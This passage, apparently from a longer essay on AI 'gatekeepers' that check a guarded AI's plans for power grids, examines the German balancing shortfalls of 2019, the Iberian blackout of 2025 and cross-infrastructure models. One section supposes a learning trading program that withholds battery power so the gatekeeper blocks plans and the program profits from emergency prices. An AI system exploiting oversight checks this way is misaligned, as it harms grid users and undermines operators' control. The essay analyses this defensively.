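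Prices on 12 June show how strong the incentive was. The imbalance price peaked that day at €376.57 per megawatt-hour, in the quarter-hour when the shortage was greatest. On the exchange, power for that quarter-hour sold for as much as €1,300. The average German wholesale price over May and June was €35.22, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Electricity trade in May and June 2019* (2019). Only some trades were at the highest price, but around the peak even the average price of quarter-hour trades was well above the imbalance price.

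### Reserve rules

Many companies told the regulator that the operators had simply cut reserve too far. In late 2018 the operators held only 641 megawatts of minute reserve, the slower kind, and the regulator admitted that this had worried it. The operators held 1,006 megawatts in the spring of 2019 and raised this to 1,952 in the summer. Even with the summer amount, total reserve would have been only about 3,800 megawatts, or 40% of the peak shortage. The regulator thought it would be extremely inefficient to buy enough reserve to cover another shortage like the one on 12 June.

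The rules for buying reserve mattered more than the quantity, because they affected the imbalance price. A company that offers reserve sets one price for being ready and another for any energy it delivers. Until 2018 the operators chose offers by the first price alone, so companies charged little for being ready and very high prices for energy. On 17 October 2017 the operators had to use energy priced at €77,777 per megawatt-hour, and the imbalance price rose above €24,000. To protect companies that pay the imbalance price from such high charges, the regulator required the operators to consider both prices when choosing offers.

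Reserve energy then became cheap, so it cost traders little to be short. A rule intended to protect traders from high imbalance prices had weakened their incentive to balance. In July 2019 a court in Düsseldorf struck down the new auction method, and the operators returned to the old one at the end of the month.

### What investigators established about the traders

The regulator opened proceedings against six companies over their balancing obligations and found that five had broken them: Centrica, Danske Commodities, Statkraft, Energie Vertrieb Deutschland and Optimax Energy. Bundesnetzagentur (2020) reported that some had included power they didn't have in their generation forecasts. The finding amounted to a warning. Only the system operators could cancel a company's balancing contract, which would in effect shut it out of the market.

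In a separate inquiry into market manipulation, investigators searched more than 100 million items of trading and balancing data and found 21 suspicious situations involving three companies, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020). In October 2021 the regulator fined Energi Danmark €200,000 over eight situations and Optimax €175,000 over seven, though both could still appeal. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) explains that, shortly before delivery was due, both had offered power that they neither had nor intended to obtain.

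These findings show that some companies broke the rules and that prices made this profitable, but not how much of the 9,700 megawatts was deliberate. The fines were small compared with the possible gains. At the widest price gap on 12 June, about €923 per megawatt-hour, a company could have made €175,000 by selling roughly 190 megawatt-hours that it didn't have.

The investigation was slow partly because network companies had up to six weeks to report the totals for each balancing group. The four system operators also pointed out that their contracts didn't let them share this data with one another, so none of them could add up a company's position across Germany. A gatekeeper that assumed companies would meet their balancing obligation would have faced the same limits. That assumption failed before noon on 12 June, but the records showing which companies were responsible might not have arrived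 until late July.

The operators had bought power on the exchange to reduce the shortage, and they also asked for an investigation into whether the sellers had actually delivered it. If an operator buys 500 megawatts from a seller that doesn't have them, the shortage stays the same and the purchase raises the market price, which makes it more profitable to be short.

### Changing the imbalance price

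The German formula already contained two safeguards against this behaviour, and both failed in June. Under one of them, the imbalance price could not fall below the average price of hourly trades on the exchange when the grid was short. But companies usually balance with quarter-hour trades, which can be much more expensive. In the hour before noon on 12 June, the hourly average was only €114.05, so this floor did not affect the imbalance price, which was already €376.57.

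The other safeguard was a surcharge of 50%, or at least €100, whenever the operators used more than 80% of their reserve. During the six hours when the shortage exceeded the reserve, the surcharge applied in only 10 of the 24 quarter-hours. When the operators called on emergency help, their use of the ordinary reserve fell below 80%, so measures taken because the shortage was so severe could remove the penalty for causing it.

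The regulator repaired the formula in stages. From February 2020 the surcharge depended on the total imbalance that the operators had to cover, however they covered it. The regulator conceded that this change alone wouldn't have removed the incentive in June 2019. In July 2020 it added a new link to the exchange price. According to the system operator Amprion's description of the formula, *Modellbeschreibung der reBAP Berechnung* (2021), this link uses both quarter-hour and hourly trades and keeps the imbalance price a minimum distance from the resulting index.

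The surcharge still had a weakness. When energy from reserve was cheap, the surcharge came to exactly €100 however large the shortage became, so companies could include it in their calculations. In May 2021 the regulator approved a replacement, described in Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss BK6-20-345* (2021). A minimum price now follows a curve that starts when the imbalance reaches 80% of the reserve the operators have calculated they need. For a shortage, it amounts to

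minimum price = p + (2B − p) × ((x − 0.8R) / (0.2R + E))²,

where x is the imbalance, R the reserve, E the interruptible demand and emergency capacity under contract, p the exchange index plus the minimum distance, and B the highest bid that the exchange accepts.

Suppose R is 3,000 megawatts, E is 1,600, p is €200 and B is €10,000. The minimum price is €200 at an imbalance of 2,400 megawatts, about €1,440 at 2,950 and about €5,150 at 3,500. With the old surcharge, a price of €200 would have become €300 at all three levels. The minimum price has no upper limit, so each further company that goes short raises it for all the others.

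Companies that did nothing wrong also pay the new price. One whose power station breaks down during a shortage pays the same €5,150 as one that gambled by selling power it never had. Companies had raised this objection to the earlier reforms, and it is a real drawback of relying on price.

### Whether the change worked

The evidence that imbalances fell is limited. In mid-August 2019 the government reported higher imbalance prices and a "disciplining effect" on companies since the return to the old reserve auctions, but those auctions had been back for only two weeks. The record from before the shortfalls is longer. The regulator introduced the surcharge after critical shortages in the winter of 2011/12, and reported no further imbalances that threatened the grid until the winter of 2018/19. Such imbalances returned after reserve energy had become cheap, which fits the view that price had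 been keeping companies in balance, although other things also changed during those years.

The later reforms are harder to judge because several changes came close together. Within a year of June 2019, the operators had bought more reserve, the auctions and the formula had changed, and five companies had received warnings. A convincing test would compare quarter-hours with similar forecasting errors before and after each change.

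VKU, the association of municipal utilities, had asked the regulator to wait until it understood the causes. VKU (2019) agreed that causing a dangerous shortage should never be profitable, but objected to imposing new rules on every company with so little evidence. The regulator could reasonably act sooner, because the formula clearly made being short profitable at times, regardless of which companies had exploited it.

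In December 2019 the regulator tightened the balancing obligation and required network companies to send the operators more detailed metering data. The operators gained some authority from these changes, but not the right to approve trades or tell a company what to buy. The regulator wanted to make the old interface assumption hold again by making violations expensive.

### Models of past conduct

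A power line also responds to the operator's actions, but always according to the same physical laws. When the operator changes a market rule, traders reconsider what is profitable and may do things they have never done before.

The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976, in an argument known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using statistical models of past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that people had behaved as they did partly because of the old policies, so the patterns in the data could change as soon as a government acted on them.

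It applies directly to a gatekeeper that learns about the market from records. Suppose that the total shortage, in megawatts, is

shortage = 500 + 10 × (market price − imbalance price),

and that the second term counts only when the market price is higher. If the imbalance price has always been higher in the past, the records show a shortage of 500 megawatts every time. A model fitted to them has no way of estimating the 10, and would predict that a lower imbalance price makes no difference. The gatekeeper might then approve a cheaper reserve plan that happens to bring the imbalance price €200 below the market price, and the shortage would rise to 2,500 megawatts. More years of the same records wouldn't help.

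Designers could model the traders' motives instead of their habits. In Germany, this would have given fairly good warning, because the weakness was visible in the formula. Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss BK6-19-552* (2020) acknowledges that there had been doubts for some time about using the hourly price. But predicting the size of a shortage would be the most demanding form of boundary creep, because designers would need up-to-date knowledge of each company's contracts, how much risk it accepts and how seriously it takes the law.

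### Limits on positions

A gatekeeper does not have to predict how traders will behave if something limits how much they can oversell. Suppose 100 companies trade in a market and none can sell more than 10 megawatts beyond what it has bought or can generate. Deliberate overselling then adds at most 1,000 megawatts to a shortage, whatever the companies want or expect. If honest forecasting errors add at most 1,500 megawatts, the total is at most 2,500, which a reserve of 2,898 covers. This applies the limit on the importer's swing in the earlier reserve example to a whole market.

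The Lucas critique does not apply to such a limit if companies cannot evade it. A company might split itself into five subsidiaries and claim five allowances, so the limit would have to apply to the owner. Somebody would also have to check each sale before accepting it, using live data about generation and contracts that German operators did not have in 2019. A limit on trading also cannot prevent shortfalls caused by the weather. A company with 2,000 megawatts of wind turbines may end up 300 megawatts short unintentionally.

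A high imbalance price needs less supervision but gives a weaker guarantee. It makes a shortage unprofitable but still possible, because a company may misjudge the price or earn more elsewhere from the disruption. A proof that relied on the price would have to assume that traders avoid losses, which is usually true but not guaranteed.

The two approaches can work together. A gatekeeper can observe the market price and estimate the imbalance price in advance, as German traders did. As long as being short would lose money, it could use the normal range for market errors. If the gap between the two prices reversed, so that being short became profitable, it would have to switch to a much wider range, with emergency reserve to match. On 12 June that range would have had to reach at least 9,700 megawatts, so the gatekeeper would probably have blocked most proposals. It could have identified the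 price reversal as the reason without a model of any company.

Some traders disagree that every company should balance its own account. Statkraft, one of the companies that later received a warning, argued during the consultation that companies should help to balance the whole system, and cited the Netherlands and Britain, where it said this works. A company with a surplus helps when the grid is short of power, so traders' responses can act as a form of reserve. Statkraft accepted that the operators would have to publish more about the state of the grid for this to work.

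More information can also produce too large a response. Suppose the operator announces a shortage of 1,000 megawatts, and 30 companies with batteries each supply 100 megawatts to earn the high imbalance price. The grid now has a surplus of 2,000 megawatts. If the companies all reverse in the next quarter of an hour, it is short again. A gatekeeper would need to limit the combined response, even though every company was trying to help.

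### Traders that learn automatically

Software makes such responses faster, and batteries are well suited to software control because they can switch between buying and selling almost at once. A program that learns by trial and error doesn't need a model of the imbalance formula. It tries different bids, records the profit and repeats the profitable ones. A German quarter-hour market allows 96 trials a day, or about 35,000 a year. The regulator issued its first fines for manipulation 28 months after the June shortages, enough time for more than 80,000 trials.

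Such a program could also learn to exploit the gatekeeper. Suppose it controls a battery that can supply 100 megawatts for an hour, and the market price is €80 per megawatt-hour. If it sells everything, it earns €8,000. One day it holds back 40 megawatts. The guarded AI's plan now has too little reserve, so the gatekeeper blocks it, and the backup controller buys emergency power at €600 per megawatt-hour. The program sells the 40 megawatts at that price and earns €28,800 in total. It will probably hold power back again because doing so earned more, even though it has no model of the gatekeeper.

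The gatekeeper's certificate could be correct throughout, since the gatekeeper prevented an unsafe plan. The operator can remove most of the reward by buying reserve in advance from several competing sellers, so that no single battery can make a plan fail. It can also cap what the backup controller pays, although too low a cap might leave the controller without power in a real emergency.

Programs like this would also complicate enforcement. European law treats an offer as manipulation if it is likely to give misleading signals about supply, so an automated offer could count as manipulation whatever its owner intended. But in the German cases the regulator also relied on the companies having had no intention of obtaining the power they were selling. A company whose software discovered the same trade could say that it had only told the program to make money. A limit that blocks the sale doesn't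 require anyone to establish intent.

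## Telecoms, electricity and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Telephone masts and internet exchanges need electricity, and grid operators need telecoms to read their meters and control power stations. A failure in either system could therefore spread to the other and back. The most cited mathematical argument for this danger is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2010.

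### Two networks that fail together

The model has two networks of equal size, one of power stations and one of the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with a computer, and neither works without the other. A node must also stay connected to the main body of its own network. If some power stations fail at random, the damage spreads in rounds:

1. The computers paired with the failed stations stop.
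2. Some surviving stations have lost their connection to the main body of the power network, so they stop too, along with their computers.
3. These losses cut other computers off from the main body of the computer network, and those computers and their stations stop.
4. The new gaps cut off more power stations, and the process repeats until nothing else loses its connection.

Let k be the average number of links per node and p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure. A large random network on its own keeps a large connected part if p is above 1/k. Two coupled networks with the same k need p to be above 2.4554/k. If k is 4, a single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, but a coupled pair can lose only about 39%.

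The pair also collapses much more suddenly. The equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give these results for k = 4:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

When 40% of the nodes fail, the working share of the coupled pair drops to 53%, 43% and then 39% in the first three rounds. It then falls by only a point or two per round for a while, so an observer might think the damage was levelling off. After the thirteenth round 18% of the nodes still work, and after the fifteenth none do.

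Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make a single network more resistant to random failures. Coupling two networks reverses this effect, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, which a cascade can easily cut off.

The *Nature* version illustrated the process on a map of Italy, using data on the power grid and an internet network involved in the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. The physicists linked each internet server to the nearest power station, removed one station and followed the failures back and forth between the two networks. A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), describes an example in which losing one station blacks out more than half the system.

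The map shows how such a cascade could happen, but it doesn't reconstruct the 2003 blackout, which began when a heavily loaded Swiss line touched a tree. A second Swiss line failed about 24 minutes later, Italy's remaining links to its neighbours overloaded, and the Italian grid collapsed within three minutes of losing them. Power flows can explain that sequence without an internet failure.

### When a telecoms link makes a grid safer

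In this model, a link between the networks can only do harm, because the computers never do anything useful with the information they receive. Real operators install telecoms to find overloaded lines and relieve them before they fail.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) included this benefit in a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. In the model, power from a failed line moves to other lines and may overload them. A control centre collected measurements every minute and cut generation or demand where that would relieve an overload. It could monitor and control only the places its telecoms reached. A journal published a version of the paper in 2017.

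They compared three assumptions about how failures pass between the two networks:

| Version | Effect of a power failure on telecoms | Effect of a telecoms failure on power | Effect of more telecoms links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None, because batteries take over | None, because telecoms don't fail | Safer grid |
| Non-ideal | A telecoms node may fail if its area loses power | The control centre can't see or control that place | Safer grid |
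| Vulnerable | As in the non-ideal version | Generation and demand there also shut down at once | Less safe grid |

For each setting, they simulated 1,000 random failures and counted how often the grid could still serve at least half of its demand. When 5% of the nodes failed at the start, adding links helped steadily in the ideal and non-ideal versions. Adding links did harm in the vulnerable version, though only slightly when they measured the average demand served. They also ran the two-network model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the same grid, and the safest number of links in that model was zero.

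The results differ mainly because Buldyrev and colleagues assume that a power station stops when it loses its signal, whereas in the more realistic versions it keeps running without supervision. Buldyrev and colleagues also treat any piece that breaks away from the main network as dead, but in the Polish model such a piece can keep supplying customers if it contains enough generation.

Korkali and colleagues may overstate the benefits, since the control centre in their model always calculates the best response from correct measurements. But in Ohio in 2003, the alarms had stopped and the coordinator's state estimator was not working. The model also leaves out attackers, who could use the same links to send harmful instructions.

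Other work reaches a more mixed conclusion. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) studied links between networks that carry the same kind of load, such as two power grids. A few links reduce the largest cascades because each network can absorb some of the other's excess load. With too many links, overloads spread between the networks more easily, and large cascades become more frequent.

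A gatekeeper could learn most of what it needs to know about the link between telecoms and power without modelling the telephone network, from two facts: how long the telecoms keep working without mains power, and what each power station does when it loses its signal. A rule that stations must then carry on with their last instruction would rule out the vulnerable version of this link.

Korkali and colleagues used a simplified calculation of power flows that ignores changes in voltage. They acknowledge that its assumption that no reactive power flows is not particularly good. Reactive power was central to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, so a joint model of electricity and telecoms built on that calculation would have missed the blackout's cause.

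### How voltage gets too high

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, and a small area of France lost it briefly. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 55 million. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators, regional centres and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were not affected. One member came from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), this was the first blackout on the European grid caused by excessive voltage.

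Reactive power is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Coils, such as those in motors, absorb it and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage. A transmission line does both, but on balance it absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of power and supplies it when it carries little. Operators sometimes switch lines off at night so that the remaining ones carry more and the voltage stays down.

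Sending reactive power a long way requires large voltage differences, so operators have to control reactive power locally. For voltage, unlike frequency, a gatekeeper therefore needs a detailed model of the surrounding area more than a rough model of the continent.

Wind and solar generated about 70% of Spain's electricity that day, much of it in the south-west. Only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage control, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west. Red Eléctrica had told another station to connect, but it couldn't do so in time.

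### From oscillations to collapse

The grid began to oscillate half an hour before the blackout. In an oscillation, power and voltage swing up and down because generators, or the electronics that connect solar and wind plants, push against each other. The first oscillation stayed within Iberia and repeated about every 1.6 seconds. Bialek reports that investigators traced it to the controls of a renewable plant that they did not name. In the second oscillation, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe about every 4.8 seconds, a pattern that operators knew well.

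Red Eléctrica stopped both oscillations by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France, disconnecting some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) and changing the settings of the direct-current link with France. The panel found that these measures followed a protocol agreed with the French operator and damped the oscillations. But most of them raised the voltage. With more lines sharing less power, each line absorbed less reactive power, and the disconnected reactors absorbed none.

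Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that at 12:32 voltage on the main grid was still below 420 kilovolts, within its limits, with no notable oscillations. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a technical reconstruction, puts the complete blackout of the peninsula at 12:33:27, less than a minute and a half later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | First oscillation begins and lasts about five minutes |
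| 12:19 | Second oscillation begins and lasts about three minutes |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Spain loses 208 MW of small wind and solar plants, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Generators in Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Generators in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
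| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:27 | Blackout is complete |

Each loss of generation pushed the voltage higher, because the disconnected plants had been absorbing reactive power and the lines that had carried their output were now more lightly loaded. The higher voltage then made more plants disconnect. The three large losses increased in size, which is consistent with a feedback fraction above one, but three events are too few to measure it.

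Automatic devices cut off customers when the frequency fell. This defence had limited the damage in 2006, but it couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Cutting demand also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The direct-current link to France made the shortage of power worse, because its new setting held the flow constant and Spain kept exporting after its own generators had started to disconnect.

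### What Red Eléctrica was missing

At first, a Red Eléctrica spokesperson quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ said that the main grid had no incidents before the blackout and that the power loss came from causes "outside" it, perhaps in power stations or smaller grids. In its own analysis, published in June 2025, the operator said that some plants had disconnected when they shouldn't have and others had broken the rules on voltage control (Red Eléctrica, 2025). It had assumed in its usual daily calculations that every plant would meet its obligations.

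That was an interface assumption, and it failed. The Spanish rules required conventional stations to match the reactive power that the operator asked for at least 75% of the time, so a station could miss the target for six hours a day and still comply. The rules didn't specify how quickly a station had to respond to a change in voltage, and a station that fell short faced no financial penalty. The panel found that some stations had not met even the 75% requirement, though it said some might have had exemptions. According to pv magazine, the operator had no live view of the difference between the reactive power it needed and what the generators were supplying.

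Most wind and solar plants instead absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A solar plant producing 100 megawatts might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If it cut its output to 50 megawatts because the price had fallen, it would absorb only 10, even if the voltage was already too high. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. The operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025, months after the blackout.

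Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal allowed only 420. Meyer-Tien writes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. Some could therefore leave the grid while the voltage was still within the permitted range. Many plants also had protection settings that differed from those the rules required.

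Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

Knowledge that lay entirely outside the operator's own grid played a smaller part:

| What was missing or wrong | Where it lay | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How much the damping measures would erode the voltage margin | Red Eléctrica's own grid | Study oscillations and voltage together |
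| Reactive power that conventional stations really absorbed | Stations connected to that grid | Live measurements and penalties |
| Voltage at which plants would really disconnect | Plants and their private connections | Inspect the settings |
| Output of generators below 1 MW | Local distribution networks | More data, or a worst-case allowance |
| How the link with France would behave | Shared with the French operator | Test the link's settings for loss of generation |

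Local networks provide the strongest argument for a wider model. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026) lists limited observability and small generators among the contributing factors. The net demand of local networks rose by about 317 megawatts in the last minute before the Granada loss, and the investigators couldn't tell whether rooftop solar panels had disconnected or customers had used more power. The investigators' evidence on the smallest generators came partly from a single manufacturer of solar inverters. German operators had lacked the same kind of data in 2006.

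A safe allowance for rooftop panels might have been enough, because the operator needed to know how much generation could be lost at a given voltage, not which roofs had panels. But that allowance would not have corrected the assumption that large plants were following the rules.

More modelling of other countries would have helped even less. Damian Cortinas, who chairs the operators' association, told Reuters that doubling Spain's links with its neighbours would not have prevented the blackout, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. Digital Substation, a trade publication, says that coordination calculations that morning had shown the system was secure. *The Iberian Blackout* reproduced the collapse on a standard test network, so a model much smaller than the European grid can show the mechanism, provided it includes voltage.

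There had also been warnings before the blackout. An EPRI technical note describes persistently high voltage in Spain that repeatedly breached the limits, and frequent disconnections of generators and customers. An operator that checked its assumptions against each disconnection could have learned that they were too optimistic. Ammann wants to pair a gatekeeper's proofs with this kind of monitoring.

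People still disagree about how to share the blame, and the panel's job didn't include assigning liability. According to Balkan Green Energy News, the Spanish government's committee said that the system had too little voltage control and that some plants had disconnected, apparently improperly. Bialek places the underlying fault with a country that expanded renewables quickly but paid less attention to changing how it ran its grid. The British energy research centre UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanation that there was too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency.

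ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the Portuguese and French operators gave the panel their data promptly, but that a lack of cooperation from organisations in Spain made it harder to reach conclusions. An operator that wants to check its assumptions about power stations may therefore need the authority to compel data from companies already connected to its grid.

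### How a gatekeeper would have fared

If a guarded AI had proposed reconnecting the ten lines to stop the oscillations, a gatekeeper whose safety specification covered only line flows and frequency would have approved the plan, because extra lines reduce the load on the others. If the specification also covered voltage, the verifier could have calculated the rise in voltage, but it might still have approved the plan because the voltage stayed within Spain's legal limit.

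The gatekeeper would have blocked the plan only if its model included the voltages at which plants might disconnect in practice and allowed for some plants breaking the rules. Even then, a veto would not have been enough, because an unchecked oscillation can also damage a grid. The backup controller would have needed another way to damp the oscillation, or more reactors already connected to hold the voltage down while it did so.

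How far the gatekeeper needed to model would have depended on where it was. Portugal had a tighter voltage limit than Spain and used its wind and solar plants to control voltage. No generators there had disconnected by 12:33:18, but a few seconds later Portugal lost its entire supply. For a gatekeeper in Portugal, the failure did lie in a neighbouring system.

A detailed model of Spain would probably not have prevented the blackout in Portugal, because the Portuguese operator would have had to build it from information that Red Eléctrica itself lacked. An observability area based on flows between lines would not have revealed the false assumptions about Spanish power stations. Portugal could instead have assumed that it might lose the Spanish grid without warning and prepared to run alone. That bound is simple but expensive, because Portugal was importing from Spain at the time and would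 have needed enough fast reserve to replace the imports, as well as protection that separated the two grids before the high voltage and falling frequency crossed the border.

### When the phones failed

Telecoms played no visible part in the collapse. The last minute and a half was too short for batteries at telephone masts to run down, so a failure could not spread from the grid to the telephone network and back, as it does in the coupled model. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a delay can make it valid for two systems to rely on each other's guarantees. The batteries supplied that delay, but in many places they ran out before the power returned.

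Beck Peccoz (2025) told internet engineers in the talk *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* that fixed networks without batteries failed at once, mostly in the part that connects homes and offices. He said mobile data lasted about two hours and mobile calls about four.

Measurements show that the failure was less uniform. The network-testing company Ookla found, in an analysis published by the mobile operators' association GSMA, that the share of users with no service rose sharply within half an hour, as small sites with little or no battery power shut down. After two hours, about 12% of users on the worst-hit network had no service. More sites failed through the afternoon, and TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience* reports that more than half of mobile users in some Spanish regions had no signal at the peak.

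As masts failed and home broadband stopped, more people tried to use the remaining masts, which could become too busy to be useful. Some operators coped better than others. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025) credits the Portuguese operator MEO with investing heavily in backup batteries. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* says that operators could keep sites on air for longer by using energy-saving settings. On the morning of 29 April, the Spanish operator MásOrange said that more than 90% of its network had recovered, according to BeBeez.

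Diesel generators extended the backup at some sites but depended on fuel deliveries. According to Beck Peccoz, companies could not refill the tanker lorries that supplied the generators because petrol stations had stopped working and traffic jams blocked the roads. Internet Society's *When the lights went out* found that generators at one large data centre began to fail hours into the blackout. That failure disturbed global internet routing more than the loss of power across two countries had.

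Modelling the telephone network looks like a clear case of boundary creep, because the model would also need to include diesel, the roads and petrol stations needed to supply it, and the electricity the petrol stations need. A gatekeeper can avoid this by counting only the battery and fuel already at the mast. If those would power the mast for four hours, the restoration plan must not rely on it for longer.

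Portugal fully restored its supply at 12:22 a.m. on 29 April, about 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain did so at 4 a.m., after almost 16 hours. Four hours of battery power would have run out at about 4:30 p.m. on the first day, long before either country had fully restored supply.

It isn't clear that the loss of telecoms delayed the restoration. Grid operators usually have their own communications with battery backup, so a dead mobile network doesn't necessarily cut a control room off from its substations. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, called the recovery "quite rapid", but he also wanted telecoms guaranteed for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, and more tests of the power stations that can start without outside electricity. The panel's briefing lists communication among the parts of restoration that need work, but doesn't estimate how many hours communication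 problems added to the restoration.

A 24-hour guarantee would have covered the whole outage in Spain with about eight hours to spare. It would also be much simpler than a joint model, because the telecoms companies could choose their own batteries, generators and fuel stores. Somebody would still have to pay for them and check that they worked.

### Britain's joint model of power, water and telecoms

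Britain has tried a joint model on a smaller scale. The Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) began in 2021 as part of the National Digital Twin programme. A digital twin is a computer model of real equipment that its users update with data from the equipment. The University of Warwick's *Three major UK utility providers form new partnership* announced the programme's agreement with Anglian Water, BT and UK Power Networks, an electricity distributor.

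According to the Energy Networks Association, Anglian Water contributed data on its water and sewerage equipment, BT and its network company Openreach on their communications equipment, and UK Power Networks on its local electricity network. The model combined these data with information about floods.

Its first version was deliberately simple. According to DAFNI, the research computing service that held the data, equipment worked if it was dry and failed if it was wet. The model then traced how failures spread from one company's network to another's. For example, if a flooded substation lost power, pumping stations and communications equipment that relied on it could also fail. This showed that three companies' records could be joined well enough to trace such cascades, but it did not test the model against a real flood or measure how many failures the companies could avoid.

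Suppose a substation stands on a flood plain and supplies ten pumping stations and telephone exchanges on higher ground. Each site's owner might consider it safe because it would not flood. The joint model would show all ten failing if the substation flooded. A flood wall around the substation might cost £2 million, while ten generators, one for each site, might cost £300,000 each, or £3 million in total. The wall would be cheaper, but the electricity company would have to build it, and much of the benefit would go to the water and telecoms companies.

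CReDo could show that choice but had no authority to make it. UK Power Networks' *Pillar*, part of its digital plans, describes the project as a decision-support tool that should give the company better insight into other companies' critical equipment connected to its network. The companies shared data by agreement and kept control of their own investment and operating decisions, which puts CReDo at the lowest level of authority.

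Even that level requires trust, because a record of which substation supplies which telephone exchange would help an attacker as well as a flood planner. CReDo's partners used a formal agreement and a shared secure service, and its successor developed rules on security and data sharing. *CReDo Alpha Show and Tell* (2024), a presentation on that successor, places security and legal frameworks between the companies' own systems and the shared model. One of its selling points is that users can see which other organisations they depend on. For many purposes, a list of those organisations may be more useful than the full model, as with the gas circuits in Texas.

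The model has grown since 2021. The second phase, led by Connected Places Catapult, an innovation body, extended the work to extreme heat. Anglian Water's *CReDo* attributes this to the 2022 heatwave, when the temperature in its region reached 40.3°C and many water sites were affected or needed emergency cooling. Its successor, CReDO+, adds gas networks and helps companies compare investments.

According to Hartree Centre's *Digital twins aim to uncover ‘Climate Crisis’ impact on national infrastructure* (2025), UK Power Networks was helping to develop and test CReDO+ in March 2025. UK Power Networks says the project has won funding for large-scale trials from a programme run by the energy regulator, Ofgem, with Innovate UK, and that its partners include NESO and Thames Water. The project also aims to sell the platform. Its model has therefore spread to more hazards, industries and companies,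 but it is still a planning tool and cannot give the companies instructions.
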